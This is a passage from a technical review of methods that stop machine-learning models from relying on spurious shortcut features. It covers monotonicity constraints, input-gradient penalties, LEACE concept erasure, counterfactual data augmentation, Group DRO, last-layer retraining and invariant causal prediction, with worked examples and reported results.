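Suppose the designer requires that asthma not lower the predicted risk. Without this constraint, the fitted asthma term would be negative, so training would usually set it to zero, the nearest permitted value. That removes the dangerous rule, but the model still treats asthmatics as average patients and can still use wheezing as a proxy for asthma. A constraint on direction also doesn't stop the model from using a non-causal feature whose link has the expected sign. In the three-variable example, X₂ rises with Y, so requiring an increasing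 function of X₂ leaves its weight at 15/16.

The curves in the pneumonia model show where monotonicity constraints would help or hurt. Predicted risk rises with age, then seems to drop above 100. Caruana and colleagues attribute this drop to overfitting on very few patients, so a constraint would help by removing it. But predicted risk is lowest for body temperatures between 36°C and 40°C, so requiring it to rise with temperature would hide the danger of a low temperature.

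A medically correct constraint can still cause wrong predictions because of how the data is coded. In the records, 91% of patients have a heart rate of zero, which means normal or not measured, and there are no values between 40 and 120. If a designer required risk to be lowest in the normal range and to increase towards both extremes, the model would have to give patients coded as zero at least as much risk as those with a heart rate of 20.

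### Built-in symmetry

A designer may know a transformation that changes the non-causal feature without changing the label. For digits printed in one of two colours, swapping the colours is such a transformation. Given any network h, one can define

f(x) = ½[h(x) + h(swap(x))]

Swapping the colours of the input only exchanges the two terms, so it leaves the output of f unchanged for any weights of h, even if colour matches the label in every training image. The same averaging works for larger sets of transformations if each one can be undone and combining any two gives a transformation that is also in the set.

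Some architectures build in a symmetry more efficiently. A convolutional network applies the same filters at every position and then pools the results, which makes it roughly insensitive to where an object appears. A network that sums over the items in a list ignores their order.

The method requires a transformation that someone can compute, and there is no simple formula for turning a pasture into a beach. It also fails if the transformation changes the label. A digit classifier that is invariant to half-turns gives the same output for a 6 and for the 9 made by turning it upside down, no matter how many labeled digits it is trained on.

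### Penalising input gradients

With images, it is often easier to mark where a misleading feature is than to describe a transformation that removes it. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, use such marks to train a network with the loss

L(θ) = −Σₙ Σₖ yₙₖ log pₙₖ + λ₁ Σₙ Σⱼ (Aₙⱼ · ∂/∂xₙⱼ Σₖ log pₙₖ)² + λ₂ Σᵢ θᵢ²

pₙₖ is the predicted probability that example n belongs to class k, and yₙₖ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The λ₁ term contains the derivative of the log-probabilities with respect to input j, which measures how much they change when that input changes slightly. The mask Aₙⱼ is 1 if input j should not matter for example n and 0 otherwise. The λ₂ term is an ordinary penalty on large weights.

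Ross and colleagues shrink the gradients of irrelevant inputs instead of enlarging those of relevant ones, because even a relevant input can rightly have a small gradient far from the decision boundary. With two classes, the penalized derivative is (1 − 2p) times the slope of the log-odds, where p is the probability of one class. The penalty is therefore zero where the model is undecided and grows as it becomes confident. The classification error and the gradient penalty are both sums over examples, so adding data does not weaken the constraint if the same share of examples have masks.

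Ross and colleagues tested the method on handwritten digits with a grey patch in a random corner. In training, the shade of the patch revealed the digit exactly, and in the test set it was random. Ordinary training reached 99.6% accuracy on the training set but only 55% on the test set. With the patches masked, test accuracy rose to about 96%, the same level the network reached on normal digits.

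They also built small images that a network could classify either by the four corner pixels or by three pixels in the top row. Both rules fitted every training image, but with ordinary training, the network always learned the corner rule. Masking the corners made it switch to the other rule. The switch required masks for about 1,000 images (5% of the data), or for only 50 when every training batch included some masked images.

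Validation data that contains the same misleading patches is no help in choosing λ₁. Ross and colleagues recommend raising λ₁ until the gradient penalty is about as large as the classification error. In their tests, being off by a factor of ten made little difference, but with a far larger λ₁ the network did no better than guessing.

The main weakness is that a gradient describes only the effect of very small changes. The grey patches came in ten shades, 25 levels apart. A network's output could stay constant near each shade and change sharply between shades, so that its gradient was zero at every training example even though its answer depended entirely on the patch. The recovered test accuracy suggests that this did not happen here, but the loss does not prevent it.

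Someone also has to supply the masks. *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior* (2022) describes the method as one of several that let a user correct a model's explanations. Ross and colleagues propose starting without masks by training one model, masking the inputs with the largest gradients, training another model, and repeating. On the grey-patch digits, the second model matched normal accuracy, but some later ones used the patches again. Someone who knows the subject still has to choose between the models.

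### Concept bottlenecks

A concept bottleneck predicts the label in two steps. A network first estimates a list of named concepts from the input, such as whether an animal has a hump, horns or a long neck. A second, usually simpler, model then predicts the label from those estimates alone. Grass isn't on the list, so the second model doesn't receive it as an input. The designer has to know which concepts are enough for the task, and most versions need someone to annotate them in the training examples.

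But the first network still receives the whole image as input. If every animal with horns in the training data stands on grass, the network may learn to predict horns from grass. Annotating horns does not prevent this, because the annotations also match the presence of grass. A user who checks individual concepts can catch the mistake when the network predicts horns in an image of an empty pasture. The mistake is harder to catch when the only output is "cow".

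Information about the background can also leak through the exact values of the estimates. If the network outputs 0.93 for horns on grass and 0.91 for horns on sand, the second model can use the difference. Training the two parts together encourages such leakage if it lowers the error on the label. Rounding each estimate to 0 or 1 limits the leak, since ten yes-or-no concepts can distinguish at most 1,024 cases. If a concept needed to predict the label is missing, the second model loses accuracy, and the designer may be tempted to allow some leakage to recover it.

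### Erasing a concept from a representation

Many systems use a large pretrained network to turn each input into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and train a small model on the embeddings. A designer who has examples labeled with the unwanted attribute Z can remove information about Z from the embeddings without retraining the large network.

Belrose and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, give an exact solution for linear models. They prove that the following are equivalent:

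- No linear model can predict Z from the embedding better than a constant can, for any convex loss.
- The average embedding is the same for every value of Z.
- Every coordinate of the embedding has zero covariance with Z.

Equal averages are enough because they make a linear model's average prediction the same in every group. Under a convex loss, replacing the predictions in a group with their average never increases the expected loss, so a constant prediction does at least as well as the linear model.

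Many projections achieve this, and LEACE chooses the one that changes the embeddings least in mean squared distance:

r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − E[X])

The matrix W rescales and decorrelates the embedding so that it has equal variance in all directions. P then keeps only the part of the result along directions that covary with Z. W⁺ converts that part back to the original scale, and the formula subtracts it from x. For a yes-or-no attribute, this removes at most one direction.

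Belrose and colleagues used the method to remove gender from BERT embeddings of short biographies. The accuracy of a linear model that used the embeddings to predict each person's profession fell from 79.3% to 77.3%. The typical gap between men and women in how often the model recognised members of a profession fell from 0.198 to 0.084. Refitting the model on the erased embeddings raised accuracy to 78.1% but widened the gap to 0.158.

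The guarantee covers the average over all biographies, not the average within each profession, which may explain how a gap could remain. A small example makes the difference clear. Suppose an embedding consists of just the label Y and the attribute Z, each 0 or 1 with equal probability, and that they agree 80% of the time. The only combination that has zero covariance with Z is Y − 0.6Z, up to scale:

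| Y | Z | Y − 0.6Z |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | −0.6 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.4 |

The average is 0.2 for both values of Z, so a linear model learns nothing about Z. But the four values are all different, so a nonlinear model can recover Z perfectly. Even a linear model can recover Z perfectly among examples with the same label.

He, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that this conflict is general. If a yes-or-no label is associated with a yes-or-no attribute, erasure over the whole population must either remove all linear information about the label or leave linear information about the attribute within at least one label class. Erasure can also make the task harder. In the table, it shrinks the gap between the two most common cases, (0, 0) and (1, 1), from 1 to 0.4, so a little noise would lead a classifier to confuse them more often.

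He and colleagues then examined 19,237 chest X-rays, in which the label was a collapsed lung and the attribute was a chest tube. About 88% of patients with a tube had a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of those without one. After LEACE, the embeddings alone predicted the tube less well than the diagnosis alone did. But the tube was still detectable among patients with the same diagnosis, which an audit that stopped at the first result would have missed.

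Their alternative, TC-LEACE, removes differences between the attribute's groups within each label. In the small example, this leaves Y itself. On the X-rays, it recovered most of the linear accuracy lost with LEACE, and its within-diagnosis leakage was no more than a preset margin above LEACE's. By design, it keeps whatever the diagnosis reveals about the tube. The work was aimed at privacy, but the diagrams in the previous section imply that this is also the appropriate choice for a shortcut that the label causes.

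Other linear erasers involve different trade-offs. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) contrasts LEACE with SPLINCE, which also preserves the embedding's covariance with the task label, and RLACE, which trains a projection against a linear model trained to recover the concept. He and colleagues show that SPLINCE still faces the conflict because it has the same goal across the whole population. *MidSteer* (2026) proves that one way of steering a generative model away from a concept is equivalent to LEACE when the model's activations have zero mean and their dimensions are uncorrelated with equal variance.

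Linear erasure can also remove far too much, because LEACE removes any direction that covaries with the concept, even slightly. *Shared Canonical Component Removal Beyond Expert Views* (2026) treats a whole second embedding as the concept and constructs a case in which LEACE must set the original embedding to zero.

The more serious limit is that nonlinear models may still recover the erased information, and most models built on embeddings could be nonlinear. Belrose and colleagues report that earlier nonlinear erasure methods, each designed around one kernel, did not generalise well to other kernels. They conjecture that hiding information from all nonlinear models also destroys useful information, unless the method's designer knows in detail how the data arose.

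### Stronger regularisation against hidden common causes

All these constraints require the designer to name the feature. Janzing considers a case in which they only suspect that hidden common causes distort the weights. The inputs X affect Y through Y = Xa + E, where a contains the true causal weights, but hidden causes influence both X and the remainder E. With unlimited data, ordinary regression converges to

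a + Σ_XX⁻¹ Σ_XE

where Σ_XX is the covariance matrix of the inputs and Σ_XE is their covariance with E. With a small sample and no hidden causes, chance correlations between X and E produce an error of the same form. Janzing proves that if the hidden causes act on X and E through suitable random weights, the two kinds of error have the same distribution. Ridge and lasso regression, which penalise the squared or absolute size of the weights, reduce overfitting by shrinking them. They can therefore also reduce confounding, even with unlimited data.

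Cross-validation, the usual way to set the penalty's strength, tests the model on held-out data. It regularises too weakly here because the held-out data contain the same confounding. Janzing instead estimates the strength of confounding from the direction of the unpenalised weight vector. Under his assumptions, confounding pushes this vector towards combinations of inputs that vary little. He then increases the penalty until the weight vector is as short as the estimate implies.

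In simulations with 30 inputs and 1,000 examples, he counted a run as a success if the error in the weights was clearly lower than it was both without a penalty and with every weight set to zero. Ridge regression succeeded in 69% of runs with his method and 8% with cross-validation. For the wine data without alcohol, his method reduced the relative error from about 0.8 to 0.45 with ridge and 0.35 with lasso, while cross-validation left it near 0.8.

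One assumption is that Y does not affect X, which the three-variable example violates. As the penalty grows, ridge regression there reduces the weight on the effect X₂ from 15 times the weight on the cause X₁ towards twice that weight, but never below. Another assumption is that the causal weights and the confounding have no special alignment with each other. *Causal Regularization* also includes a bound for nonlinear models, which requires many more independent hidden causes than the model class can track. Janzing says the bound offers qualitative insight but little practical guidance, because its main quantities are unobserved.

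A penalty on the size of weights does not take into account which inputs are causes. *Fairness is Not Flat* (2026) reports that an absolute-value penalty removed education and hours worked from a model and left only one input, whether the person was a husband. *Epistemic Regret Minimization* (2026) claims that standard regularisation cannot separate a shortcut from a cause without evidence from interventions. Janzing avoids this limit only by assuming a particular kind of confounding, and he asks readers not to quote his result without mentioning how strong his assumptions are.

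## Changing the training data so that the feature stops predicting

The constraints in the previous section change the model. One can instead change the training data until the unwanted feature no longer predicts the label, so that using it doesn't help a model trained in the ordinary way. This can be done by altering the examples or by changing how much weight each one gets.

### Augmentation as a simulated intervention

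Data augmentation means training on altered copies of the examples, such as rotated or recoloured pictures, while keeping their labels. In *Selecting Data Augmentation for Simulating Interventions*, Ilse, Tomczak and Forré (2020) explain when this can remove a shortcut. In their causal diagram, a hidden common cause, such as the country where a photograph was taken, influences both the animal and the landscape. Assigning landscapes at random would break the link between the two, but it would require moving real animals, such as taking a cow to a desert. Randomly changing the colours of existing photographs can have much the same effect.

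This works only if the change affects nothing but the landscape. Write h_d for the features that the environment causes, h_y for those that the label causes, and g for the process that turns both into a picture. Ilse and colleagues require that

aug(g(h_d, h_y)) = g(do(h_d), h_y)

where do(h_d) replaces the landscape features with random values. In other words, altering the finished picture must give the same result as altering the landscape before taking it. Random changes of hue meet this condition for cows and camels if colour is irrelevant to the animal. They would not meet it for a model that sorts ripe tomatoes from unripe ones.

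The result also depends on whether the original pictures are kept. Suppose digits come in two colours, and colour agrees with the label 95% of the time. Adding one randomly recoloured copy of each digit lowers the agreement only to 72.5%, so colour remains useful. Replacing the originals with such copies lowers it to 50%, and so does adding a copy of each digit in the opposite colour. Both methods work whatever the original agreement was, even 100%. A model trained this way gains nothing, on average, from using colour, but unlike the colour-averaging network in the previous section, its design doesn't guarantee that it ignores colour.

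Ilse and colleagues also propose a way to choose among ten standard augmentations. For each one, they train a classifier to predict the environment from augmented pictures, then select the augmentation that makes this classifier least accurate. They report that the method beat all the others they tried on three benchmarks. The method could fail when some animals are more common in some environments, because the animal's shape then helps predict the environment, and an augmentation can lower the classifier's accuracy by damaging the shape. Ilse and colleagues acknowledge that users usually cannot verify that they have changed all of the landscape features and none of the animal's.

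### Text edited to flip the label

Randomly changing the words of a review would destroy its meaning. In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) paid people to edit text so that its label changed, with as few edits as possible. For example, an editor could turn a negative review of a horror film into a positive one. Both versions would contain "horror" and every other word the editor left alone, so those words don't predict the label within the pair, and nobody has to know in advance which of them are shortcuts.

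The researchers took 2,500 film reviews from IMDb and showed each to two workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. The workers had to make the opposite label apply, keep the text coherent and avoid unnecessary changes. Kaushik and colleagues inspected every edited review and rejected about 2%, mostly because the sentiment had not changed or the text was spam. They then trained several classifiers and tested them on both original and edited reviews. These are the accuracies, in per cent, for a linear classifier based on word frequencies and for BERT:

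| Training reviews | Linear, original | Linear, edited | BERT, original | BERT, edited |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,700 original | 80.0 | 51.0 | 87.4 | 82.2 |
| 3,400 original | 85.1 | 54.3 | 90.2 | 86.1 |
| 1,700 original, 1,700 edited | 83.7 | 87.3 | 88.5 | 95.1 |

The last two rows compare equal amounts of data. Replacing half of the original reviews with edited ones lowered each model's accuracy on original reviews by less than two points and raised the linear model's accuracy on edited reviews by 33 points. Some of that gain may come from learning the editors' habits, since the same pool of workers wrote the training and test edits, and BERT distinguished edited reviews from originals 77.3% of the time. Reviews from other sources are a better test, and BERT's accuracy on these rose from 80.0% to 85.1% on Amazon, from 79.3% to 82.9% on Twitter and from 85.3% to 89.4% on Yelp.

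Kaushik and colleagues repeated the exercise for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether a hypothesis follows from a premise, contradicts it, or neither. In the standard dataset, SNLI, the hypothesis alone is often enough to predict the answer. Workers edited either the premise or the hypothesis and left the other unchanged. Three other workers checked each pair, and the researchers discarded about 9% of the data.

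The same hypothesis now appeared with all three labels, so it was much less predictive of the correct one. A network given only hypotheses scored 60.2% on the original test set after training on 8,300 original pairs, and 44.0% after training on an equally large mix of original and edited pairs. For BERT, which was given both the premise and the hypothesis, training on the mix lowered accuracy on original pairs from 77.8% to 73.5% and raised it on pairs with an edited premise from 44.6% to 64.6%. The whole study cost $10,778 in payments to workers.

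### Edits that cover only some of the causes

A follow-up paper, *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (2020), found that adding edited pairs helped models on text from other sources, but no more than adding a similar number of ordinary pairs. The edited pairs made models worse on some challenge examples.

Joshi and He (2021) argue in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* that edited data can teach a model to ignore features that do affect the label. If editors always flip the label by changing a verb, the numbers in the text stay the same while the label changes. Numbers are then as uninformative in the edited data as a real shortcut, so the model learns to ignore both, even though changing "two children" to "three children" can also make a true hypothesis false.

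They analyse this with a linear model in which the label is 1 or −1 and each feature is a multiple of the label plus noise. Suppose there are four causal features with multiples of 0.5 and one shortcut with a multiple of 1, all with noise of variance 1. The task is anti-causal, so "causal" here means that a feature's link to the label is stable. Without edits, least squares uses all five features. Once the shortcut turns into pure noise, the mean squared difference between its predictions and those of the best shortcut-free rule is 0.17. If editors flip all four causal features, the difference is zero. If they flip only one, the model drops the other three along with the shortcut and the difference rises to 0.30, so incomplete edits can be worse than none.

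To test this on real text, Joshi and He sorted the edited SNLI pairs by type of edit and trained RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, on one type at a time. Each training set had 1,400 examples. These are some of the accuracies on each type of test edit, in per cent:

| Training data | Word replaced | Words inserted | Negation changed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unedited pairs | 75.2 | 74.9 | 69.3 |
| Word replaced | 79.7 | 68.6 | 66.0 |
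| Words inserted | 67.8 | 79.3 | 55.0 |
| Phrase replaced | 77.1 | 76.4 | 66.8 |

Training on one narrow type of edit improved accuracy on that type and reduced it on the others. Training on phrase replacement did better, probably because it is a broad category that includes many single-word changes. Accuracy on text from other sources also rose as Joshi and He added more types of edit while keeping the total number of examples fixed.

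With all types included, edited data still helped only in sets of fewer than about 2,000 examples. On another inference dataset, it raised BERT's score slightly, from 59.7% to 60.2%, but lowered RoBERTa's from 73.8% to 70.0%. RoBERTa had seen more text in pretraining and may already have learned more of the causal features. These figures may not carry over to current models, but the difference between BERT and RoBERTa suggests that stronger models gain less from narrow edits.

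Editing can even create shortcuts. Inserting "not" is an easy way to produce a contradiction, so negation words predicted contradiction more strongly in the edited SNLI data than in the original. Joshi and He tested models on pairs where the hypothesis contained a negation but did not contradict the premise. Accuracy was 63.3% after training on unedited data and 55.7% after training on edited data.

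### Edits written by language models

Language models now make such edits easy to produce, so much of the work is in checking them. An edit has to give the intended label and leave everything else unchanged, and the first requirement is easier to check. *iFlip* (2026) has a model revise its edits in response to feedback and measures how often they flip the label. Across its experiments, the revised edits flipped the label on average 98.4% more often than edits from a single attempt. The study also used human evaluation, which matters because an automatic classifier that relies on a shortcut could accept an edit that changes only the shortcut. According to *COFFEQA* (2026), *DISCO* (a 2023 system, not the method of the same name mentioned earlier) filters edits with a teacher model trained for the task, and this filter could have the same weakness.

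One way to limit unwanted changes is to keep part of the input constant. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) prompts the model to edit the premise as little as possible and leave the hypothesis unchanged. This protects against clues in the hypothesis, but the model could still introduce new ones into the premise.

*CoCoGEC* (2026) produces training data for grammar correction by varying the text around an error while preserving the error. It applies a longer series of checks, rejecting a candidate if the new text contains additional errors, reads unnaturally, changes the meaning or reveals the correction. It also rejects a candidate if a separate correction system would change the supposedly correct answer. The researchers then inspected a sample by hand.

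*RATE* (2024) finds that when a language model rewrites a text to change one attribute, it also alters others, such as grammar or tone. These side effects can be small and hard to notice. The method therefore has the model rewrite the text a second time to restore the original attribute. It then compares the two rewrites, instead of comparing the first with the original, so that both texts contain the model's unintended changes. The same precaution should help in training data, because if only one class contains machine-written text, a classifier can use the machine's style as a shortcut.

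A few bad edits may be tolerable. In *COCO-Counterfactuals* (2023), which pairs generated images with captions, removing the pairs that human annotators had labeled incorrectly made little difference to models trained on the rest. The benefit of generated edits also varies. *Parallel Universes, Parallel Languages* (2026) tested models trained on machine-written edits against human-written ones in several languages. Robustness generally improved on one dataset, SIB200, but augmentation across languages generally reduced it.

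### Editing at test time

Someone who uses a model through an interface often cannot retrain it. Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, edit the input instead. A second language model writes one version of the text for each value s of the shortcut, and the final prediction is the weighted average

f(x) = Σₛ wₛ M(τ(x, s))

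where τ(x, s) is the text rewritten to have shortcut value s, and M is the original model's probability for label 1. If the edits are perfect and the weights do not depend on the shortcut value in x, neither does the prediction. This is the counterfactual invariance defined earlier.

Equal weights give usable but badly calibrated predictions. Suppose a model uses biographies to distinguish two equally common professions, and gender agreed with the profession in 95% of the training data. In one biography, the job details alone imply an 80% chance of the first profession. A model that has learned the training distribution outputs 98.7% for one gender and 17.4% for the other, and their equally weighted average is 58%. The best weights are the probabilities of each gender given the job details in the training data, here 0.77 and 0.23, which give 80%. Matton and colleagues prove that, under their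 assumptions, averaging with any fixed weights ranks examples in the same order as the best shortcut-free predictor.

The method estimates the best weights from the probability that the original model assigns to each edited text. This can fail if the editor writes less natural text for one value than for another. The method therefore checks, among other things, whether one value nearly always receives most of the weight, and uses equal weights if it does. On two text benchmarks and six language models, the method often came close to fine-tuning on balanced data.

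The theory assumes that every combination of label and shortcut occurred in training. If gender had always matched the profession, the model might have learned to predict from gender alone. It would then output 1 for one gender's version of a biography and 0 for the other's, so the plain average would be 50% for every biography.

### Penalising differences between versions of one object

Sometimes several versions of the same object already exist, such as photographs of one person on different days. Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen (2017), in *Conditional Variance Penalties and Domain Shift Robustness*, propose a method called CoRe for such data. It groups examples that share both a label and an identity, and penalises differences between the predictions within a group. If Sⱼ is the j-th of m groups and μⱼ is its average prediction, the penalty is

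C = (1/m) Σⱼ (1/|Sⱼ|) Σ_{i∈Sⱼ} (f(xᵢ) − μⱼ)²

The training loss becomes the ordinary error plus λC. An example with no partner adds nothing to the penalty, so only a fraction of the data needs identities.

In the three-variable example, where X₁ causes Y and Y causes X₂, two versions of an object could share X₁ and Y but have different noise in X₂. The predictions aX₁ + bX₂ then differ only because X₂ differs, and the penalty is b². With s = 15, the best weight on X₂ is 15/(16 + λ). It falls from 0.94 at λ = 0 to 0.13 at λ = 100 and 0.015 at λ = 1,000, but never reaches zero.

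This fits the first of two theorems by Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen, which concerns arbitrarily large changes in "style", their term for features that may shift. For a logistic regression on images that depend linearly on style, ordinary training has an unbounded worst-case loss. CoRe approaches the lowest possible worst-case loss as the amount of data and λ grow, if there are at least as many grouped examples as dimensions of style. The second theorem covers small changes, for which the worst-case loss is approximately the ordinary loss plus √ξ times the typical standard deviation of the loss within a group, where ξ measures the size of the change. Someone who expects larger changes should therefore use a larger penalty.

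In two simulated tasks with 20,000 examples, of which 500 were grouped, ordinary training had errors of about 51% and 58% on test data with a changed style. CoRe reduced both to nearly zero. It also works with augmented pictures, by grouping each picture with its altered copies. Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen report that CoRe then needs fewer altered copies than ordinary augmentation to reach the same test error.

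The shortcut has to vary within the groups, though the designer doesn't have to name it. If every photograph of a particular cow shows grass, the penalty doesn't discourage the model from using grass. Causal features must stay the same within each group. If two X-rays of one patient show a disease at different stages, the penalty discourages the model from using that difference.

### Giving rare examples more weight

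Reweighting changes how much each example counts without changing the examples themselves. It requires someone to record each example's group, meaning its combination of label and shortcut value. Suppose the shortcut agrees with the label in 950 of 1,000 examples and disagrees in the other 50, and each set is split evenly between two labels. Giving each of the 50 a weight of 950/50 = 19 makes the two sets count equally. The shortcut then agrees with the label in half of the weighted data, so it no longer predicts the label.

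The price is precision. A standard formula for the number of equally weighted examples that would give an equally precise average is

(Σw)² / Σw² = (950 + 50 × 19)² / (950 + 50 × 19²) = 3,610,000 / 19,000 = 190

So the 1,000 examples have an effective sample size of about 190, because 50 of them carry half the total weight. Collecting ten times as many agreeing examples would raise it only to 199, and it can't exceed 200 without more exceptions. Discarding agreeing examples until 50 remain, instead of reweighting, would leave 100 examples.

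*Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025) points out that a few examples also represent their group poorly, however heavily they are weighted. For example, fifty photographs of cows on beaches may all show brown cows. The problem grows with each additional shortcut. If two shortcuts each disagree with the label 5% of the time, independently for a given label, only two or three examples in 1,000 disagree with both.

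### Training on the worst group

Another option is to minimise the error of whichever group currently has the highest. This method is known as group distributionally robust optimisation, or Group DRO. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) describes its objective, which amounts to

minimise over f: the maximum over groups g of E[loss of f | group g]

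Suppose one classifier uses only the shortcut, and another uses only the causal features and has a 10% error rate in every group. On the 1,000 examples, the first is wrong 5% of the time and the second 10%, so ordinary training selects the first. The second has the lower error rate with balanced weights (10% against 50%) and in the worst group (10% against 100%). Minimising the worst error over environments failed in the three-variable example because the shortcut worked in both environments, whereas here the shortcut is always wrong in two of the groups.

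A large network can undermine this reasoning by memorising the 50 exceptions. Sagawa and Hashimoto (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, observed that once a network fits the training data perfectly, its error is zero in every group, and Group DRO has nothing left to improve. Weighting has a similar problem, since multiplying an error of zero by 19 leaves it at zero. Sagawa and Hashimoto therefore combined Group DRO with either an unusually strong penalty on the size of the network's weights or early stopping. This raised accuracy in the worst group by 10 to 40 percentage points on one language task and two image tasks, while average accuracy stayed high.

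### Retraining only the last layer

An ordinarily trained network may have learned the causal features but given them too little weight. If so, only its last layer, a linear classifier on top of the learned features, needs correcting. Kirichenko and colleagues proposed deep feature reweighting (DFR) in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022). DFR freezes the rest of the network and fits a new last layer on a small held-out set with equal numbers of examples from every group. *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) describes last-layer retraining as the state of the art for group robustness in various settings.

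Later experiments seemed to show that retraining helps even when the held-out set is as unbalanced as the training set. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) investigated why in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*. They first suspected that held-out examples lead to a better decision boundary because the network has not yet fitted them, but their experiments on four benchmarks did not support this. Retraining gave no improvement over ordinary training when the held-out set had the same group balance as the training set. Two methods that appeared to work without group labels balanced the groups indirectly, one by equalising the classes and the other by giving more weight to examples the original network got wrong. The improvement therefore seems to come mostly from balancing the groups.

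Retraining the last layer cannot add causal features that the network never learned. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) applied DFR to medical data in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* and found that it can improve worst-group performance but leaves the model susceptible to shortcuts.

### Comparing the methods when exceptions are scarce

*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) compared several of these methods on image tasks with little data and very strong shortcuts. Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation (CFKD), which adds edited images to the training set, improved generalisation most consistently, ahead of Group DRO and DFR. Images that broke the shortcut were rare in the validation data too, as they would be in practice, which made that data unreliable for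 choosing settings or comparing models.

This result calls for some caution, partly because Bender was also the lead author of the paper that introduced CFKD. The study also applied Group DRO to networks that already relied on the shortcut, to make the methods comparable. People normally use Group DRO from the start of training. Still, the result is what we would expect from the effective-sample calculation, because editing can produce new exceptions while reweighting can only reuse the existing ones.

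If the shortcut agrees with the label in all 1,000 examples, reweighting is impossible because the required weight would be 1,000/0. Group DRO has no examples from the groups where the shortcut and label disagree, and there is no balanced set for retraining the last layer. Editing the examples still works, because changing the shortcut in a copy of each one while keeping the label gives 1,000 agreeing and 1,000 disagreeing examples, with as much variety in the causal features as the originals.

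Whoever or whatever edits the data must be able to separate the shortcut from the label. An image generator trained on the same data may be unable to do this. *Generative Interventions for Causal Learning* (2020) notes that generated images follow the joint distribution of the training data unless someone intervenes on the generator. For example, if most cows in the training data stand on grass, most generated cows would too.

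## Testing which variables predict stably across environments

Most of the methods so far require knowing, at least roughly, which feature to discount. When this is unknown but the data come from several environments, a statistical test can sometimes find the label's causes. A regression of the label on all of its causal parents is the same in every environment, as long as the environments don't directly alter the label itself. Regressions on other variables often change between environments. *Causal inference using invariant prediction* (Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen, 2015) turned this observation into a procedure called invariant causal prediction (ICP). ICP is better suited to data with a modest number of named variables, such as medical records, than to raw pixels.

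### The procedure

1. List every subset of the input variables, including the empty one.
2. For each subset, regress the label Y on it and test whether the coefficients and the residuals (the differences between Y and its predicted values) are the same in all environments.
3. Output the variables that appear in every subset that passed.

Peters and colleagues give two versions of the test for linear models. The first fits a regression to all environments except one, predicts Y in the remaining environment, and checks whether the errors are larger than chance would explain. The second, which is faster but approximate, fits a single regression to the pooled data and compares the mean and variance of the residuals in each environment with those in the other environments.

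Suppose X₁ has variance 1 in one environment and 4 in another. Y is X₁ plus noise, and X₂ is Y plus noise, where both noise terms have variance 1 in both environments. With unlimited data, the regressions come out like this:

| Subset | First environment | Second environment | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | Variance of Y is 2 | Variance of Y is 5 | Fails |
| X₂ | Slope 2/3 | Slope 5/6 | Fails |
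| X₁ | Slope 1, residual variance 1 | Slope 1, residual variance 1 | Passes |
| X₁ and X₂ | Weights 1/2 and 1/2, residual variance 1/2 | Weights 1/2 and 1/2, residual variance 1/2 | Passes |

Only X₁ is in both subsets that pass, so ICP outputs X₁, the true parent. The pair of X₁ and X₂ passes because nothing has disturbed the link between Y and X₂. If the noise in X₂ has variance 4 in the second environment, the best weights there become 0.8 for X₁ and 0.2 for X₂, and the pair fails too.

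We take the intersection because more than one subset can be invariant. Patel (2026) proves in *What Environment Invariance Identifies* that, under two conditions on the environments, a subset is invariant exactly when it contains all of Y's parents and none of Y's descendants (the variables that Y affects, directly or indirectly). An irrelevant variable can therefore belong to an invariant subset, but the set of parents is the only minimal invariant subset.

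### What the guarantee covers

If each test wrongly rejects an invariant subset at most 5% of the time, then with probability at least 95% the output contains only causal parents. This is because the full set of parents is one of the subsets tested, and whenever it passes, the intersection of the passing subsets cannot contain any other variable. The guarantee depends only on that one test, so there is no need to correct for the number of subsets.

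Peters and colleagues checked this on 100 kinds of simulated system. ICP kept the rate of false selections at or below 5%, while every other method they tried reached 40% or more in some systems. ICP was less successful at finding the complete set of parents. It was the best method for this in 23 of the 100 systems, while LiNGAM, which relies on noise being non-Gaussian, was best in 54.

They also applied ICP to the activity of 6,170 yeast genes, using 160 samples of normal yeast as one environment and strains with a deleted gene as the other. They tested each predicted cause on a strain lacking that gene, after leaving that strain out of the analysis. A prediction counted as correct if the activity of the gene it was supposed to affect fell in the top or bottom 1% of its normal range. Six of the eight predictions they could check (75%) were correct, compared with 9.2% for random guessing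 and at most two of the top eight for the other methods. When they loosened the requirement on how well the regression had to fit, 9 of 21 were correct.

The guarantee does not rule out missing parents, and a regression on only some of the parents may change between environments. For example, if Y depends on X₁ and X₃, and the two are correlated in one country but not in another, the slope from regressing Y on X₁ alone will differ between the countries. ICP can therefore output a correct but incomplete list of causes that doesn't give an invariant predictor.

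### Why the output is often short or empty

A parent can appear in the output only if every subset that lacks it fails. This requires environments that differ enough and enough data to detect the difference. In the example, the empty set fails because the variance of Y rises from 2 to 5, and about 40 examples per environment give a standard test an 80% chance of detecting this. If the variance of X₁ rose only from 1 to 1.1, the variance of Y would rise from 2 to 2.1, and the same test would need about 13,000 examples per environment. With far fewer, the empty set would usually pass and the output would be empty. With only one environment, the output is always empty if the tests make no errors.

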